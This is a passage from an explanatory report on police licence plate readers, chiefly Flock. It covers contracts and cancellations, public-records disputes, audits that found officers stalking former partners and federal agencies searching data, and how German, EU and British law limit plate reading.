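Where a state has no statute, a town's contract may be the only written limit on sharing. Flock's terms vary by state, and those for Connecticut bar it from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement, according to *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions* (Braga, 2026). Boulder, Colorado, agreed in 2022 to use the system only to gather evidence for lawful criminal investigations. Drivers suing the city allege that outside agencies could still search its data through 2025, an allegation that a judge accepted for the purposes of an early ruling (Boulder County District Court, *Order Denying Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2026). They also allege that officers can search without documenting a reason. A contract binds only the city and the company, and neither has much incentive to sue the other over a search that both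 allowed.

Towns can also vote to end their plate reader contracts. By November 2026, more than 80 cities had cancelled contracts or declined to renew them, according to Tokson. Secure Justice, a privacy group, counted more than 200 cities and agencies that ended contracts in August alone. The second count includes agencies as well as cities and probably uses different definitions, so the lower count is the safer minimum. Both are small compared with the more than 5,000 police agencies that Flock claims as users.

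Redmond, Washington, removed all 24 of its Flock cameras in November after cancelling its contract, according to KIRO 7's *Redmond removes all Flock license plate reader cameras, citing privacy concerns* (2026). In Dayton, Minnesota, however, two Flock cameras reappeared after the city had cancelled its contract and told the company not to complete any outstanding work. Residents noticed the cameras, and the city directed police to take them down.

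A town that removes its cameras stops adding to the network, but others can still record its residents. Local shops may keep private cameras, and the next town will still record cars that drive through. Local police may also still be able to search records from elsewhere. The sergeant in the Oklahoma drug case used a federal database to find a plate read from Texas, which his own city council had no power to remove.

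### Are plate reads public records?

In most states, anyone can ask a government agency for its records. Releasing plate-reader records lets residents check what police collect, but it could also let a stalker learn where a victim has been. Courts in Washington State faced this conflict after Jose Rodriguez asked several cities for images from their Flock plate readers.

Sedro-Woolley and Stanwood sued to block his request. In November 2025, Judge Elizabeth Neidzwski of Skagit County ruled that the images were public records, as 404 Media's *Judge Rules Flock Surveillance Images Are Public Records* reported. According to EFF, it made no difference that Flock stored the images, because the cities had paid for them and used them for a government purpose. A Pierce County judge ruled the opposite way in December, treating images that police had never saved as "transitory" and exempt.

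Everett's case, in February 2026, tested the arguments most fully. Rodriguez had asked for half an hour of images and data. The city's lawyer, Ramsey Ramerman, argued that unused images had nothing to do with the conduct of government, and that releasing them would let a suspicious spouse, a stalker or immigration agents track people. Judge Joseph Wilson asked why the city could invade everyone's privacy while nobody else could see the images, HeraldNet reported, and he ruled for Rodriguez. Wilson's question is a good challenge to collecting the data, but giving everyone access would make the intrusion worse. In InvestigateWest's *Washington scrambles to regulate license plate cameras that could aid stalkers*, Spokane County's sheriff described how a violent man could request every read of his former partner's car.

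Cities wanted a change in the law partly because public records requests were costly, according to the Association of Washington Cities' notice *Automated license plate reader bill passes, takes effect immediately* (2026). In March, the legislature exempted plate reads from disclosure, except for research that does not identify anyone. MRSC's *Closing the Blinds*, a guide for local governments, explains that audit logs remain open to the public, with plates and other identifiers partly redacted. Its author, Sarah Doar, thought the exemption would also defeat pending requests. A Skagit County judge disagreed and ordered Sedro-Woolley and Stanwood to hand over the images, according to Stop Flock's *Sedro-Woolley, Stanwood still required to turn over Flock camera images*. Everett settled its own case for $25,000, according to Peterson's *Everett settles Flock records case for $25K* (2026).

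Virginia exempts plate reads and audit logs from its freedom of information law. Some legislators there want more openness, according to WHRO's *Some Virginia lawmakers want more transparency for data* (2026). Washington's approach is better, because a log with the plates removed can show why police searched without showing where anyone drove. In September 2026, a Massachusetts judge similarly ordered the state police to release their camera locations and redacted search logs, after they had resisted for five years, according to ACLU of Massachusetts' *Massachusetts Court Rules State Police Must Disclose License Plate Reader Locations* (2026).

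Whether drivers may see their own records is a harder question. In December 2025, William Freeman asked Boulder's police for the images of his car. The department refused, saying its policy and its contract with Flock allowed searches only for criminal investigations. In November 2026 the Boulder County District Court let him pursue his claim for the records, along with a constitutional challenge to the cameras. A right to see their own records would let drivers learn how closely the police can follow them. But a car's registered owner may not be its only driver, and an abusive husband could use the same right to find out where his wife had been.

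## What have audits found, and what misuse do they miss?

Rules about who may search plate records work only if someone checks the searches. Audits have found officers tracking former partners, federal agencies searching cameras that state law barred them from using, and logs too vague to review. Audits have probably also missed much misuse, because an improper search often looks like a proper one, and some departments did not examine their logs until an outsider asked.

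### What an audit log records

According to *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study by the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, Flock gives each police customer two logs, one of searches by the department's own staff and one of searches of its cameras by outsiders. Each entry shows who searched and when, the plate and date range searched, the stated reason, any case number, and the number of networks and cameras the search covered.

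Neither log records search results. A department can see that someone in Texas searched for a plate, but not whether its own cameras had photographed the car. After a 2026 audit found improper searches in San Francisco, police chief Derrick Lew said the department didn't know which of them had produced a hit, according to KALW's *San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'* (2026).

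An auditor tests an entry by comparing it with other records. If the officer gave a case number, the auditor can check whether the case exists, whether the officer worked on it, and how the car was connected to it.

A police department can open its own case files and question its officers, but it has a conflict of interest because it is investigating colleagues. A state auditor can examine the same files without that conflict. Journalists and university researchers obtain search logs through public records laws and usually can't see the case files. But they can compare logs from many departments, which has exposed searches that no single department had noticed.

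### California's 2020 audit

The California State Auditor's *Automated License Plate Readers* (2020) examined in detail the Fresno and Los Angeles police departments and the Marin and Sacramento county sheriff's offices. None of the four had ever audited its officers' searches, although state law required periodic audits. The officials responsible in Fresno and Marin did not know about the requirement. Sacramento's administrator blamed a lack of staff.

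The auditors then read six months of searches. Sacramento did not require a reason or a case number, and its users left both fields blank in 66 percent of searches. Los Angeles required both, but some users typed "investigation" or a description of the car in the case number field. About 13,000 Los Angeles employees had access because the department installed the software on every computer it issued.

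Internal affairs files at the four agencies contained no cases of plate reader misuse since January 2016. The auditors were not reassured, because agencies that never check searches would have few ways to learn of misuse.

The logs also showed the age of the reads officers searched for. Reads no more than six months old accounted for 92 percent of the searches analysed in Fresno and 84 percent in Sacramento, but only 42 percent in Los Angeles, which kept its reads for at least five years. These figures weaken the case for keeping reads for years, at least outside Los Angeles. They cannot help a legislature choose between a seven-day and a 30-day limit, because the most recent age category covers six months. They also don't show whether the reads helped officers.

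The audit led to only modest changes. A 2021 bill would have required the state's justice department to write a model policy, according to the California State Auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation Responses*, but the bill did not become law. The auditor's *Report 2019-118 Recommendation 14 Responses* records that Fresno completed its first audit in June 2021.

Los Angeles has issued one formal audit since then, in 2022, according to the *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. That audit found inactive accounts that the department should have closed. Technology staff check the logs each month for particular search terms, but these checks are not meant to detect misconduct, and staff keep no formal record of them. In July 2025 they looked for "immigration" and "ICE" and found neither, though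 such a check can catch only officers who type those words. The inspector general recommended annual audits.

### The Texas abortion search and the Illinois audit

On May 9, 2025, someone at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched Flock cameras across the country for a woman's car. The search included cameras in Prosser, Washington, and the reason recorded in that town's log was "had an abortion, search for female".

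The sheriff told 404 Media that the woman's family feared she might bleed to death and that deputies wanted to get her to a hospital. Flock has disputed that anyone used its system to prosecute a woman seeking health care, according to ABC7 Chicago's *License plate reader company under investigation in Illinois speaks out*. But the UW Center for Human Rights notes that reporting in October 2025 showed the authorities had considered criminal charges against her. Deputies may have been both worried about her and investigating her. Settling the question would require the case file, because the log entry isn't enough. The entry attracted attention only because the reason recorded in it was so frank.

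Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias called the search of his state's cameras, and hundreds of other searches, illegal, according to *Illinois license plate cameras used illegally by out-of-state police, Giannoulias says* (Adams, 2025). He ordered an audit of a sample of 12 local police agencies. In August his office announced that Flock had been running a pilot program with Customs and Border Protection and lacked proper safeguards on data sharing, according to *State says Flock Safety broke the law* (2025), a news report from Oak Park, a Chicago suburb. The office said Flock's leadership had not known about the pilot. Flock paused its federal pilots nationwide.

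The auditors then found that police in another suburb, Forest Park, had given the same federal agency access through a Motorola system, as reported in the Citizen Newspaper Group's *Giannoulias audit uncovers Forest Park Police Department sharing license plate reader data*. So the problem was not limited to Flock. Auditing twelve agencies could not show how common federal access was across Illinois, but it did expose a program that affected many more agencies.

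### Border Patrol searches in Washington State

The University of Washington researchers asked 48 police agencies for their Flock logs and sharing settings, and reviewed records from more than 30. They found that the Border Patrol had searched the cameras of at least 17 agencies between May and August 2025. At least eight agencies had at some point chosen to share with the Border Patrol directly. The logs of at least ten police departments showed Border Patrol searches that the departments had never explicitly authorised.

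Those departments could not have discovered the searches by checking their lists of sharing partners. Renton's list, for example, included no federal agency, but the department's log showed Border Patrol searches. The researchers could not tell whether Flock had opened the networks itself or whether the departments had joined National Lookup without understanding what it allowed. Flock admitted that it had "communicated poorly" about federal access and moved federal users into a separate category.

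The researchers also found local officers running searches on behalf of federal agencies. On May 23, 2025, a user at the Yakima County sheriff's office made two searches across 89 networks and entered "ICE" as the reason. The searches appeared in the logs of at least ten other Washington agencies, any of which could have reported them.

Several departments seem not to have read their logs. Sedro-Woolley told the researchers that it had no audit records because it had never run the reports. Five other cities, including Everett and Kent, refused to release their logs of outside searches, arguing that the logs were not public records because staff had not reviewed them. After the study appeared, Kent, Auburn and Renton changed who could use their cameras, according to the Kent Reporter's *Kent Police change access to Flock cameras after UW report*.

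### The audits of 2026

Atlanta's mayor ordered an audit of the city's plate searches in 2026, after officers in other Georgia departments had been fired or arrested. The audit covered 115,578 searches and flagged about 79 of them, or 0.07 percent, for further review, according to *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026). The city stressed that a flagged search might be proper. The police chief expected to finish investigating the flagged searches within 60 days, and the department began monthly audits.

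San Francisco's police found 299 improper queries of the city's licence-plate data over a year, according to *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026). The minutes of the San Francisco Police Commission (2026) show that a regional intelligence centre ran the searches at the request of out-of-state and federal agencies. Lew said that immigration agencies had not accessed the data directly. In an earlier and far larger lapse, out-of-state agencies searched the city's data 1.6 million times between 2024 and 2025.

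In Redwood City, south of San Francisco, incorrect settings let unauthorised agencies and Flock employees search the police database at least 99 times in two years, The Almanac reported. The police chief said this was about 0.001% of all queries, which implies a total of nearly ten million.

| Audit | What reviewers examined | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2020 | Six months of searches at four agencies | No agency had audited its searches |
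| Illinois, 2025 | A sample of 12 local agencies | A federal border agency had access |
| Washington State, 2025 | Logs and settings from more than 30 agencies | Border Patrol had searched at least 17 agencies' cameras |
| San Francisco, 2026 | A year of queries | 299 improper queries for outside agencies |
| Atlanta, 2026 | 115,578 searches | About 79 flagged for review |
| Redwood City, 2026 | Two years of queries | At least 99 unauthorised searches |

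These figures are not rates of abuse. Atlanta counted suspicious searches by its own officers, while San Francisco and Redwood City counted searches by or for outsiders. A low figure may also mean that reviewers could not recognise a bad search. Atlanta's 0.07 percent does not show how many of the other 115,499 searches had a false reason.

### Officers who tracked partners

The clearest abuse involves officers following people they know. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists dozens of cases, most of them since 2024. The group is suing two cities over their cameras, so it has an interest in finding abuse, and most of the entries are accusations that no court has yet decided. Still, the list gives dates and places, and sometimes the number of searches.

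In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly looked up a romantic partner and the partner's ex nearly 180 times in two months. The two victims found out by entering their plates on HaveIBeenFlocked.com, a website that collects published audit logs. The officer resigned in March 2026, and the department then took away most officers' access to Flock.

In Little Rock, Arkansas, an audit found that an officer had searched for his ex-girlfriend's plates 28 times in 10 days, and the department fired him. An officer in Katy, Texas, allegedly tracked his ex-partner more than 2,000 times over 11 months. His department fired him and a grand jury indicted him. The largest total is from Lufkin, Texas, where an officer is accused of more than 10,000 searches for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew. He faces 100 felony counts, and the department switched off all its Flock cameras.

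The list does not include the reasons these officers typed. According to the Institute for Justice, officers often enter vague or inaccurate reasons, sometimes to hide misconduct.

The group says that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the cases, and that most came to light because victims complained. This may be changing, since at least six entries on its list involve misuse found by an audit, and several of those date from the summer of 2026. In Savannah, Georgia, an internal audit led to charges against three former officers and a former civilian employee, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *4 former Savannah police employees arrested for misusing Flock cameras* (2026). In Bibb County, an audit led to stalking charges against three deputies, according to Kovac's *Georgia sheriff’s deputies arrested, charged with stalking, misusing Flock* (2026). Gwinnett County's police changed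 how officers get access after three of its officers were arrested, according to CBS News' *3 Gwinnett County police officers fired, arrested*.

WSB-TV's *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (2026) reported that at least 40 Georgia officers had been arrested or were under investigation by mid-November. Georgia's officers may be no worse than those elsewhere, but its departments have been looking for misuse. A state where nobody checks would report few cases even if stalking were common.

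Reporters found some cases that departments had missed, even though the evidence was already in the search logs. In Pinellas and Indian River counties in Florida, journalists noticed odd patterns in the logs, and two officers now face criminal cases over hundreds of searches each. A *Washington Post* reporter discovered unusual searches, which led to charges against an officer in Georgetown, Indiana.

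### Why random checks miss rare abuse

If 1 search in 1,000 is improper and an auditor checks 100 at random, the chance that all 100 are proper is 0.999 to the 100th power, or about 90.5 percent. The auditor would therefore find an improper search only about 9.5 percent of the time.

| Improper searches | Chance of finding one in 100 checks | Chance in 1,000 checks | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance |
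|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63 percent | Nearly certain | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 percent | 63 percent | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | About 300,000 |

The rate in the last row is roughly the one that Redwood City's police chief gave. An auditor there would have needed about 300,000 random checks to be fairly sure of finding one of the unauthorised searches.

The table's figures also depend on the auditor recognising every improper search they check. If the auditor mistakes half of them for routine searches, and 1 in 1,000 searches is improper, the chance of finding at least one in 100 checks falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

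Audits miss misuse mainly because officers give vague reasons such as "investigation", which fit nearly any search. Without a case number, an auditor has nothing to check the search against and may have to ask the officer, who might not remember or might lie. The California State Auditor concluded that missing or inadequate detail makes it "nearly impossible" for audits to find misuse. Six years later, the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General found that officers still enter case details as free text, which makes misuse much harder to identify.

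People also cannot read every entry in a busy log. San Jose's plate database was searched about 15,000 times a day in late 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed*. At one minute per search, reviewing one day's searches would take 250 hours.

### Checks that look for patterns

Officers who stalk someone tend to search for that person repeatedly. This repetition is the most useful sign of stalking, but a random sample is unlikely to show it. If an officer had looked up an ex-girlfriend 180 times among the 115,578 searches that Atlanta audited, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 14 percent chance of including any of those searches, and a single one might look routine. A list of the plates each officer searched most often would probably show hers near the top.

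Norfolk's nearly 900 searches for one Mercedes show that repetition does not prove misuse. A reviewer has to check whether there was a case and whether the officer who searched was assigned to it.

Comparing searches with shift records can reveal officers who look people up while off duty. It can also expose a borrowed login if the account's owner was off duty when it was used. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times, so a check of his own account would have missed those searches.

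Departments could also watch for searches of plates belonging to officers' spouses, former partners and colleagues, especially where a court has issued a protective order. In Shively, Kentucky, an officer allegedly searched for his child's mother thousands of times even though she had such an order against him. But the department would need a list of its officers' relationships, which is itself sensitive.

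None of these checks would reliably catch a single search, which may be all someone needs to find a victim. San Jose police fired an officer for allegedly using Flock to track a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser. An officer searching for someone else may have no personal connection to the victim for a reviewer to notice.

### Misread plates and out-of-date hotlists

An officer can follow every rule and still stop the wrong car because the software misread the plate or the hotlist was out of date. The hotlist error often occurs when police recover a stolen car and nobody removes it from the list.

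The best recent figures come from Los Angeles, where cameras inside patrol cars raised alerts on 5,911 different plates in August and September 2025. Officers confirmed 161 alerts as correct readings but then learned that the cars were not stolen. Alerts led to the recovery of 337 stolen cars over the same two months, or about one such mistake for every two recoveries.

That ratio is rough because the software records "no action taken" unless an officer chooses another outcome, and officers at the same stop sometimes entered different outcomes. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General warns that the data is incomplete. The office also does not say how many of the 161 alerts led to a stop.

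Hotlist rules affect how often mistaken alerts happen. A stolen car stays on California's state list until the agency that entered it removes it. Plates that Los Angeles police add by hand to their own list expire after three days, while those on the county sheriff's list don't expire automatically. A short expiry would prevent many mistaken alerts but would also stop alerts for cars that are still missing, unless someone renewed the entry.

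Such mistakes can be dangerous because officers often treat the driver of a stolen car as a threat. Of the 68 Los Angeles stops that followed an alert and ended in arrest, 46 involved high-risk tactics, in which officers typically draw their guns and order people out of the car. In 2018, officers held Brian Hofer and his younger brother at gunpoint after a plate reader flagged their car as stolen. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* verified more than a dozen cases of wrongful stops or abuse. The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists more than 200 incidents, including wrongful stops and stalking. Neither collection shows how often stops go wrong, since both include only cases that became known.

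Misreads are even harder to count. The inspector general acknowledged that the software can misread a plate's letters, numbers or issuing state, but did not measure how often this happens. The UW Center for Human Rights says that Flock, unlike its major competitors, has refused to let independent analysts test its devices.

Even a tiny error rate would matter at this scale. Los Angeles' cameras made about 210 million reads in the two months. If one read in a million was a misread that matched a listed plate, the cameras would have produced about 210 false alerts. An officer who compares the photograph with the alert can catch most misreads before stopping anyone. Catching an outdated hotlist entry requires a call or a database check, and even that fails if the database is also out of date.

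### Flock's new controls

When Flock promised in August 2026 to require case codes, it also made a tool called Audit Assistance mandatory for police customers. The tool looks for abnormal searching and reports it to the department's administrator. A new feature suspends the user's account until the administrator has reviewed the searches. According to Carscoops, only about a third of customers had switched the tool on while it was voluntary. Flock says the tool had already contributed to the arrests of several officers. Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company should have required these controls sooner.

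Automatic flagging is more promising than required case codes, because it examines every search and can detect repetition that a random sample would miss. Case codes will help less than they seem to. Flock has not said that it will check them against police reports, so an officer could enter an invented number or one from an unrelated case. Officers can also skip the code in an emergency, though the system marks those searches for later review. A required code still gives an auditor something to verify, and a false code is better evidence of intent than a vague search reason such as "investigation".

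Both controls depend on the administrator, who may be the officer's friend or the person misusing the system. An alert sent only to someone inside the department would then be of little use. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the police chief resigned after allegedly using Flock to watch his ex-wife and telling other officers to track her. His deputy resigned too. In Jerome County, Idaho, the sheriff searched for his wife's vehicle hundreds of times. The state's attorney general concluded that he had committed no crime, and the sheriff retired before the end of his term.

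Audits that flag unusual behaviour by individual officers may also miss an agency that should not have access at all. The Border Patrol's searches in Washington came from dozens of users doing what their jobs required. Departments need a separate check that compares the agencies in the log with those they have agreed to share data with.

Nobody outside Flock appears to have tested these tools. The arrests show that flagging sometimes works, but not how many offenders the tools miss or how many honest detectives they lock out. An independent tester could run them on the logs from confirmed stalking cases, mixed with ordinary police searches. The Little Rock case, with 28 searches, would be a harder test than the Lufkin case, with 10,000, because a tool that flags a pattern only after 30 searches would have missed it.

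## How do Germany, the European Union and Britain limit plate readers?

German police generally need a specific reason to scan passing plates, and they must immediately delete any read that doesn't match their list. British police keep reads of all passing vehicles for a year, and their rules mainly control who may search the data. European Union law treats a plate as personal data but leaves each member state to decide how its police may use plate readers. These rules apply as soon as a camera records a plate, whereas drivers in American courts must first prove that the cameras amount to tracking.

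### Germany's first ruling

German constitutional law protects a right called informational self-determination, roughly a person's control over information about themselves. Vehicle owners used it to challenge laws in two states, Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein, that let police scan plates and check them against lists of wanted vehicles. In March 2008 the country's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, struck down both laws, according to its press release *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void* (2008).

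The judges found the laws too vague. Each let police compare plates with a list without specifying why. The list might include vehicles under police surveillance, so police could have used the cameras to map people's travel. The judges considered this much more serious than looking for stolen cars. The laws also did not make clear whether police could keep other details from the pictures, such as who was in the car.

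But the court saw no interference with a driver's rights if the system checked the plate promptly, found no match and deleted it at once without a trace. On that view, such cameras did not interfere with the rights of most drivers who passed them.

### Why a scan with no match counts

Ten years later the Constitutional Court reversed its position in a case brought by a man with homes in Bavaria and Austria, who feared that Bavaria's plate readers would scan his car on the motorway. Germany's highest administrative court had rejected his case because his plate was on no police list. It reasoned that, at worst, the software might misread his plate as a wanted one, and an officer would then delete the false match.

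Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held by five votes to two in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018) that scanning a plate interferes with the driver's rights, whatever the result. The court reasoned that police scan innocent drivers' plates on purpose, since they can't find the wanted car without checking the others. This differs from picking up data by accident and deleting it immediately, which the court accepted does not interfere with anyone's rights. Police therefore check every driver, who may drive on unhindered only if the police list contains nothing against them. The judges wrote that people in a free society may move about without having to prove that they are law-abiding. They treated speed cameras differently because those record only drivers who break the limit.

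Anyone can see a number plate, and most American judges have treated that as a reason to find no Fourth Amendment search, which ends the constitutional inquiry. The German judges thought it only made the intrusion less serious, as did the system's targeting of plates rather than faces and its deletion of most reads within seconds. They still judged the intrusion to be of considerable weight overall, because police scan secretly and check huge numbers of people who have given them no cause.

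The German approach does not require drivers to show how much of their travel the cameras recorded, a requirement that led the plaintiffs in Norfolk, Virginia, to lose their case. The man in the Bavarian case did not have to show that a camera had ever read his plate. The drawback is that judges must weigh each police purpose against the intrusion, and "considerable weight" has no precise meaning.

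### What a lawful German check requires

By six votes to one, the court held that police generally need specific grounds to scan plates, such as a specific danger or information that offenders gather at a certain place. A general wish to find wanted people is not enough. The scan must also protect something important, such as life, liberty or valuable property.

Police may compare the plates only with list entries relevant to the purpose of the scan. If they set up cameras to protect an airport, they cannot also search for every other wanted car in Germany without a separate reason. They must limit the area they scan, and they must document their grounds so that a court or the state's data protection officer can review them. They must delete reads with no match immediately, and false matches as soon as an officer notices the error.

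The court allowed some checks without specific grounds. Police may look for uninsured cars, for example, because driving itself creates risks for others. They may also scan near the border to make up for the end of border checks within the EU. Bavaria's law went too far by allowing such scans on major routes throughout the state, not just within 30 kilometres of the border.

The court left most of Bavaria's law in force. It voided the part on illegal border crossings, which only the federal parliament may regulate, and gave the state until the end of 2019 to correct other faults, including the lack of any requirement to document the grounds for using plate readers.

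German police delete plate reads immediately, so they can receive hotlist alerts but have no stored record of traffic to search. New Hampshire's three-minute limit has much the same effect. Germany also restricts the alerts by requiring police to have a reason to start scanning.

### Plates as personal data

EU law defines personal data as any information relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A plate read qualifies because the vehicle register links the plate to an owner. Anyone who collects plate reads must therefore have a lawful purpose, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete the data when they no longer need it.

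Private operators, such as car parks and shops, come under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They must tell drivers about the cameras and usually give people a copy of their data on request. Police come under the 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which each member state had to write into national law. It requires a legal basis for police use of the data, time limits for deleting or reviewing it, and logs of who consulted it. Neither law sets a number of days for keeping plate reads or requires a warrant to search them.

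National courts can be stricter. The Austrian Constitutional Court (2019) accepted that plate recognition could be a suitable way to fight crime and terrorism, but it struck down a law that let police record vehicles covertly because it found the intrusion disproportionate.

Britain kept its own versions of both sets of rules after leaving the EU. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, issues the *National ANPR Standards for Policing and Law Enforcement* (2026) on behalf of the police. Under these standards, when a private camera also supplies data to the police, each side must keep its own database and take responsibility for it. The police must also show that they need a camera at that location. In many American towns, by contrast, a shop can simply choose to let police search its cameras.

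### Seven cameras in Royston

The best-known British order against plate readers concerned Royston, a small town in Hertfordshire, north of London. It came while Britain was still in the EU and applying the EU's earlier data protection rules. Police had placed seven cameras around the town, so nobody could drive into it without being recorded, according to the BBC's *Police number plate camera scheme broke law in Royston*. People called the cameras "the ring of steel".

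Three privacy groups, Big Brother Watch, Privacy International and No CCTV, complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In July 2013 the ICO ruled that the collection was unlawful and excessive, according to WiredGov's *Police use of ‘Ring of Steel’ is disproportionate and must be reviewed*. The police had not effectively assessed the cameras' effect on privacy before installing them and could not satisfactorily explain why the cameras were needed. The ICO ordered the police to stop unless they could justify the scheme.

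By March 2014 the police had turned off five of the seven cameras, and the ICO approved the new arrangement (Allen, 2014, *Revised ANPR deployment gets ICO approval*). Residents could again drive in and out without the police recording every journey.

The regulator made the police justify the cameras, and Royston's residents did not have to sue, unlike the drivers in Norfolk. But the order applied to only one town and did not stop police from building a national network.

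### Britain's national database

That network now has 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, which together send more than 100 million reads a day to national systems, according to the police's own data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025, updated March 2026). Other passages in the assessment put the daily total above 80 or 90 million. In *Automatic Number Plate Recognition* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister gave Parliament the same figure for camera locations as the assessment gives for camera sets, and added that local councils run others.

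Britain's national systems keep each read for 12 months and local police systems keep it for 90 days, unless an investigation requires longer. At 100 million reads a day, the national systems would hold about 36 billion reads. Flock's American network makes about 20 billion reads a month, so it would hold about that many if every customer kept them for 30 days. Britain's much smaller network may therefore hold more records of past movements than Flock's.

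The national standards control searches by the purpose of the search and the age of the read.

| Purpose | Age of read | Extra approval |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary, street robbery, vehicle crime, traffic offences | Up to 90 days | None |
| The same offences | 90 days to a year | An inspector's written authority and a reason, such as late reporting |
| Serious crimes, such as rape or drug trafficking | Up to a year | None |
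| Murder, kidnapping, terrorism, national security | Up to a year | None |
| Alleged police misconduct | No separate age limit | A superintendent's written authority |

Officers need their force's permission to use the system, and most can see only the past 90 days. They must record a reason for each search, but no judge is involved. An inspector can also open the full year of records for a burglary inquiry by reclassifying it as serious, for example because the suspect is a prolific offender.

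British rules address two problems that American auditors found: outdated hotlists and misread plates. Police must review each of their hotlists at least every 28 days, and the national system deletes any list that nobody has reviewed for 56 days. Fixed cameras must detect 98 percent of visible plates and read 95 percent of those correctly. The network is so large that it could only just meet this standard and still store about five million incorrect plate numbers a day.

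### General law and police standards

No British statute deals specifically with police plate readers. Police rely on data protection law, a surveillance camera code and their duty to prevent and detect crime under common law, which comes from court decisions rather than legislation. The European Convention on Human Rights, which is not an EU treaty, requires interference with private life to have a clear legal basis, and police accept in their assessment that the common law alone may not provide one.

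The police also argue there that checking a plate against a list probably does not interfere with private life, but that storing and analysing reads probably does. The German court took a similar position in 2008 but abandoned it in 2018.

Because no dedicated statute governs the database, officials can widen access to it by revising the standards. They added the Financial Conduct Authority and the prison and probation service in February 2026, and the Insolvency Service in July. The approved list also includes tax, welfare and immigration authorities. In Virginia or Washington State, the legislature would have to approve many of these changes.

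Officials removed the intelligence services from the assessment's list of approved organisations in July 2026, according to the update history in *National ANPR Service* (2026). But the standards issued that month still allow those services access "in appropriate circumstances", so the removal may not have ended their access.

### A month of one driver's movements

Suppose a police force wants to know where a driver it does not suspect of anything has been over the past month.

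| Law | Would the records exist? | What would police need? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, under the 2018 ruling | No, unless the car was on a list | For future tracking, legal grounds for observing that driver |
| EU law alone | Depends on the member state | A national law, and a necessary and proportionate search |
| Britain | Yes | An investigation or safety concern, and a recorded reason |
| Virginia, for comparison | For the past 21 days | Reasonable suspicion of a crime, though not necessarily by this driver |

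In Germany, police could put the plate on an observation list and record its movements from then on, but they would need more than curiosity about the driver. The court accepted that such tracking can be lawful and can produce a limited profile of someone's travel. It did not examine the separate rules on when police may observe a person.

British police could lawfully search for a missing person, or for a witness to a burglary if the search was proportionate. A month falls within the 90-day period, so the officer would not need a supervisor's approval. Without an investigation or safety concern, the search would break the rules, but an officer could type a false reason, as some American officers have. The Oklahoma deputy who looked up a car because it had a California plate would not have had a valid reason in Britain. If he had entered suspected drug trafficking as the reason, he could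 have looked back a year under the access rules.

### Do police follow these rules?

The table compares legal requirements, and practice may differ from them in every country. German drivers cannot check whether police deleted their plates, because the scans are secret and should leave no trace. That is one reason the court required written grounds and outside supervision.

In Britain, the *National ANPR Service compliance dashboard* (2025) draws on a twice-yearly survey of whether police forces have reviewed their cameras and assessed the privacy risks. The survey can identify forces that admit to falling behind, but not officers who invent reasons for searches. The police judged that forces would probably misuse large extracts of data held in local systems or keep them too long, and still rated that risk as medium after accounting for their safeguards.

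There has been little outside supervision. An independent advisory group on plate readers met only once between July 2021 and April 2025, according to the Office of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC-FOI-0625-HD* (2025). The commissioner, whose job included chairing the group, left in August 2024, and the post stayed vacant until William Webster was appointed in November 2025.

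Police have not settled whether they need to keep reads for a year either. In *National ANPR Service*, they call 12 months "currently appropriate" but acknowledge that nobody looks at many of the reads before deletion, and that they must either justify the 12 months or find a period based on evidence.

Comparing how well the three systems protect drivers would require similar audits of each. These would include tests of whether police delete plate reads on time and whether the reasons they give for searches match real cases. If police ignored Germany's strict rules, those rules could protect drivers less than they appear to, and British officers may search far less than their rules allow.

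An earlier British commissioner, Fraser Sampson, said in his 2021–22 report that plate readers urgently needed a firm legal basis and independent monitoring, according to IFSEC Global, a security trade publication. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) reports that the government responded in November 2026 to a consultation on police use of facial recognition and "similar technologies". Unless the resulting reforms include plate readers, officials will still be able to change, without a vote in Parliament, who may search the national database.

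## Can the same movements be bought, or taken from the car itself?

Often they can, because private companies sell records of where cars and phones have been, and many newer cars send their location to the manufacturer. Most of the limits on police plate readers do not apply to those companies. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it buys location data without a warrant, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

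### Plates read by repossession drivers

When a borrower stops paying a car loan, the lender may send a repossession agent to take the car. Many agents search for these cars by driving around with plate readers on their own vehicles. The readers alert the agent to a wanted car and also upload all the other plates they pass to a shared database. One of the biggest such databases belongs to Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a subsidiary of Motorola Solutions, according to EFF.

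A reporter tested DRN's database in 2019 for Vice's *This Company Built a Private Surveillance Network. We Tracked Someone With It*. A private investigator looked up the plate of a driver who had consented and got dozens of sightings over several years. The results included photographs of the car outside the driver's home and in another state, where the driver had visited family. A DRN training video showed the software labelling the location of daytime sightings as a probable workplace and that of sightings between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. as a probable home.

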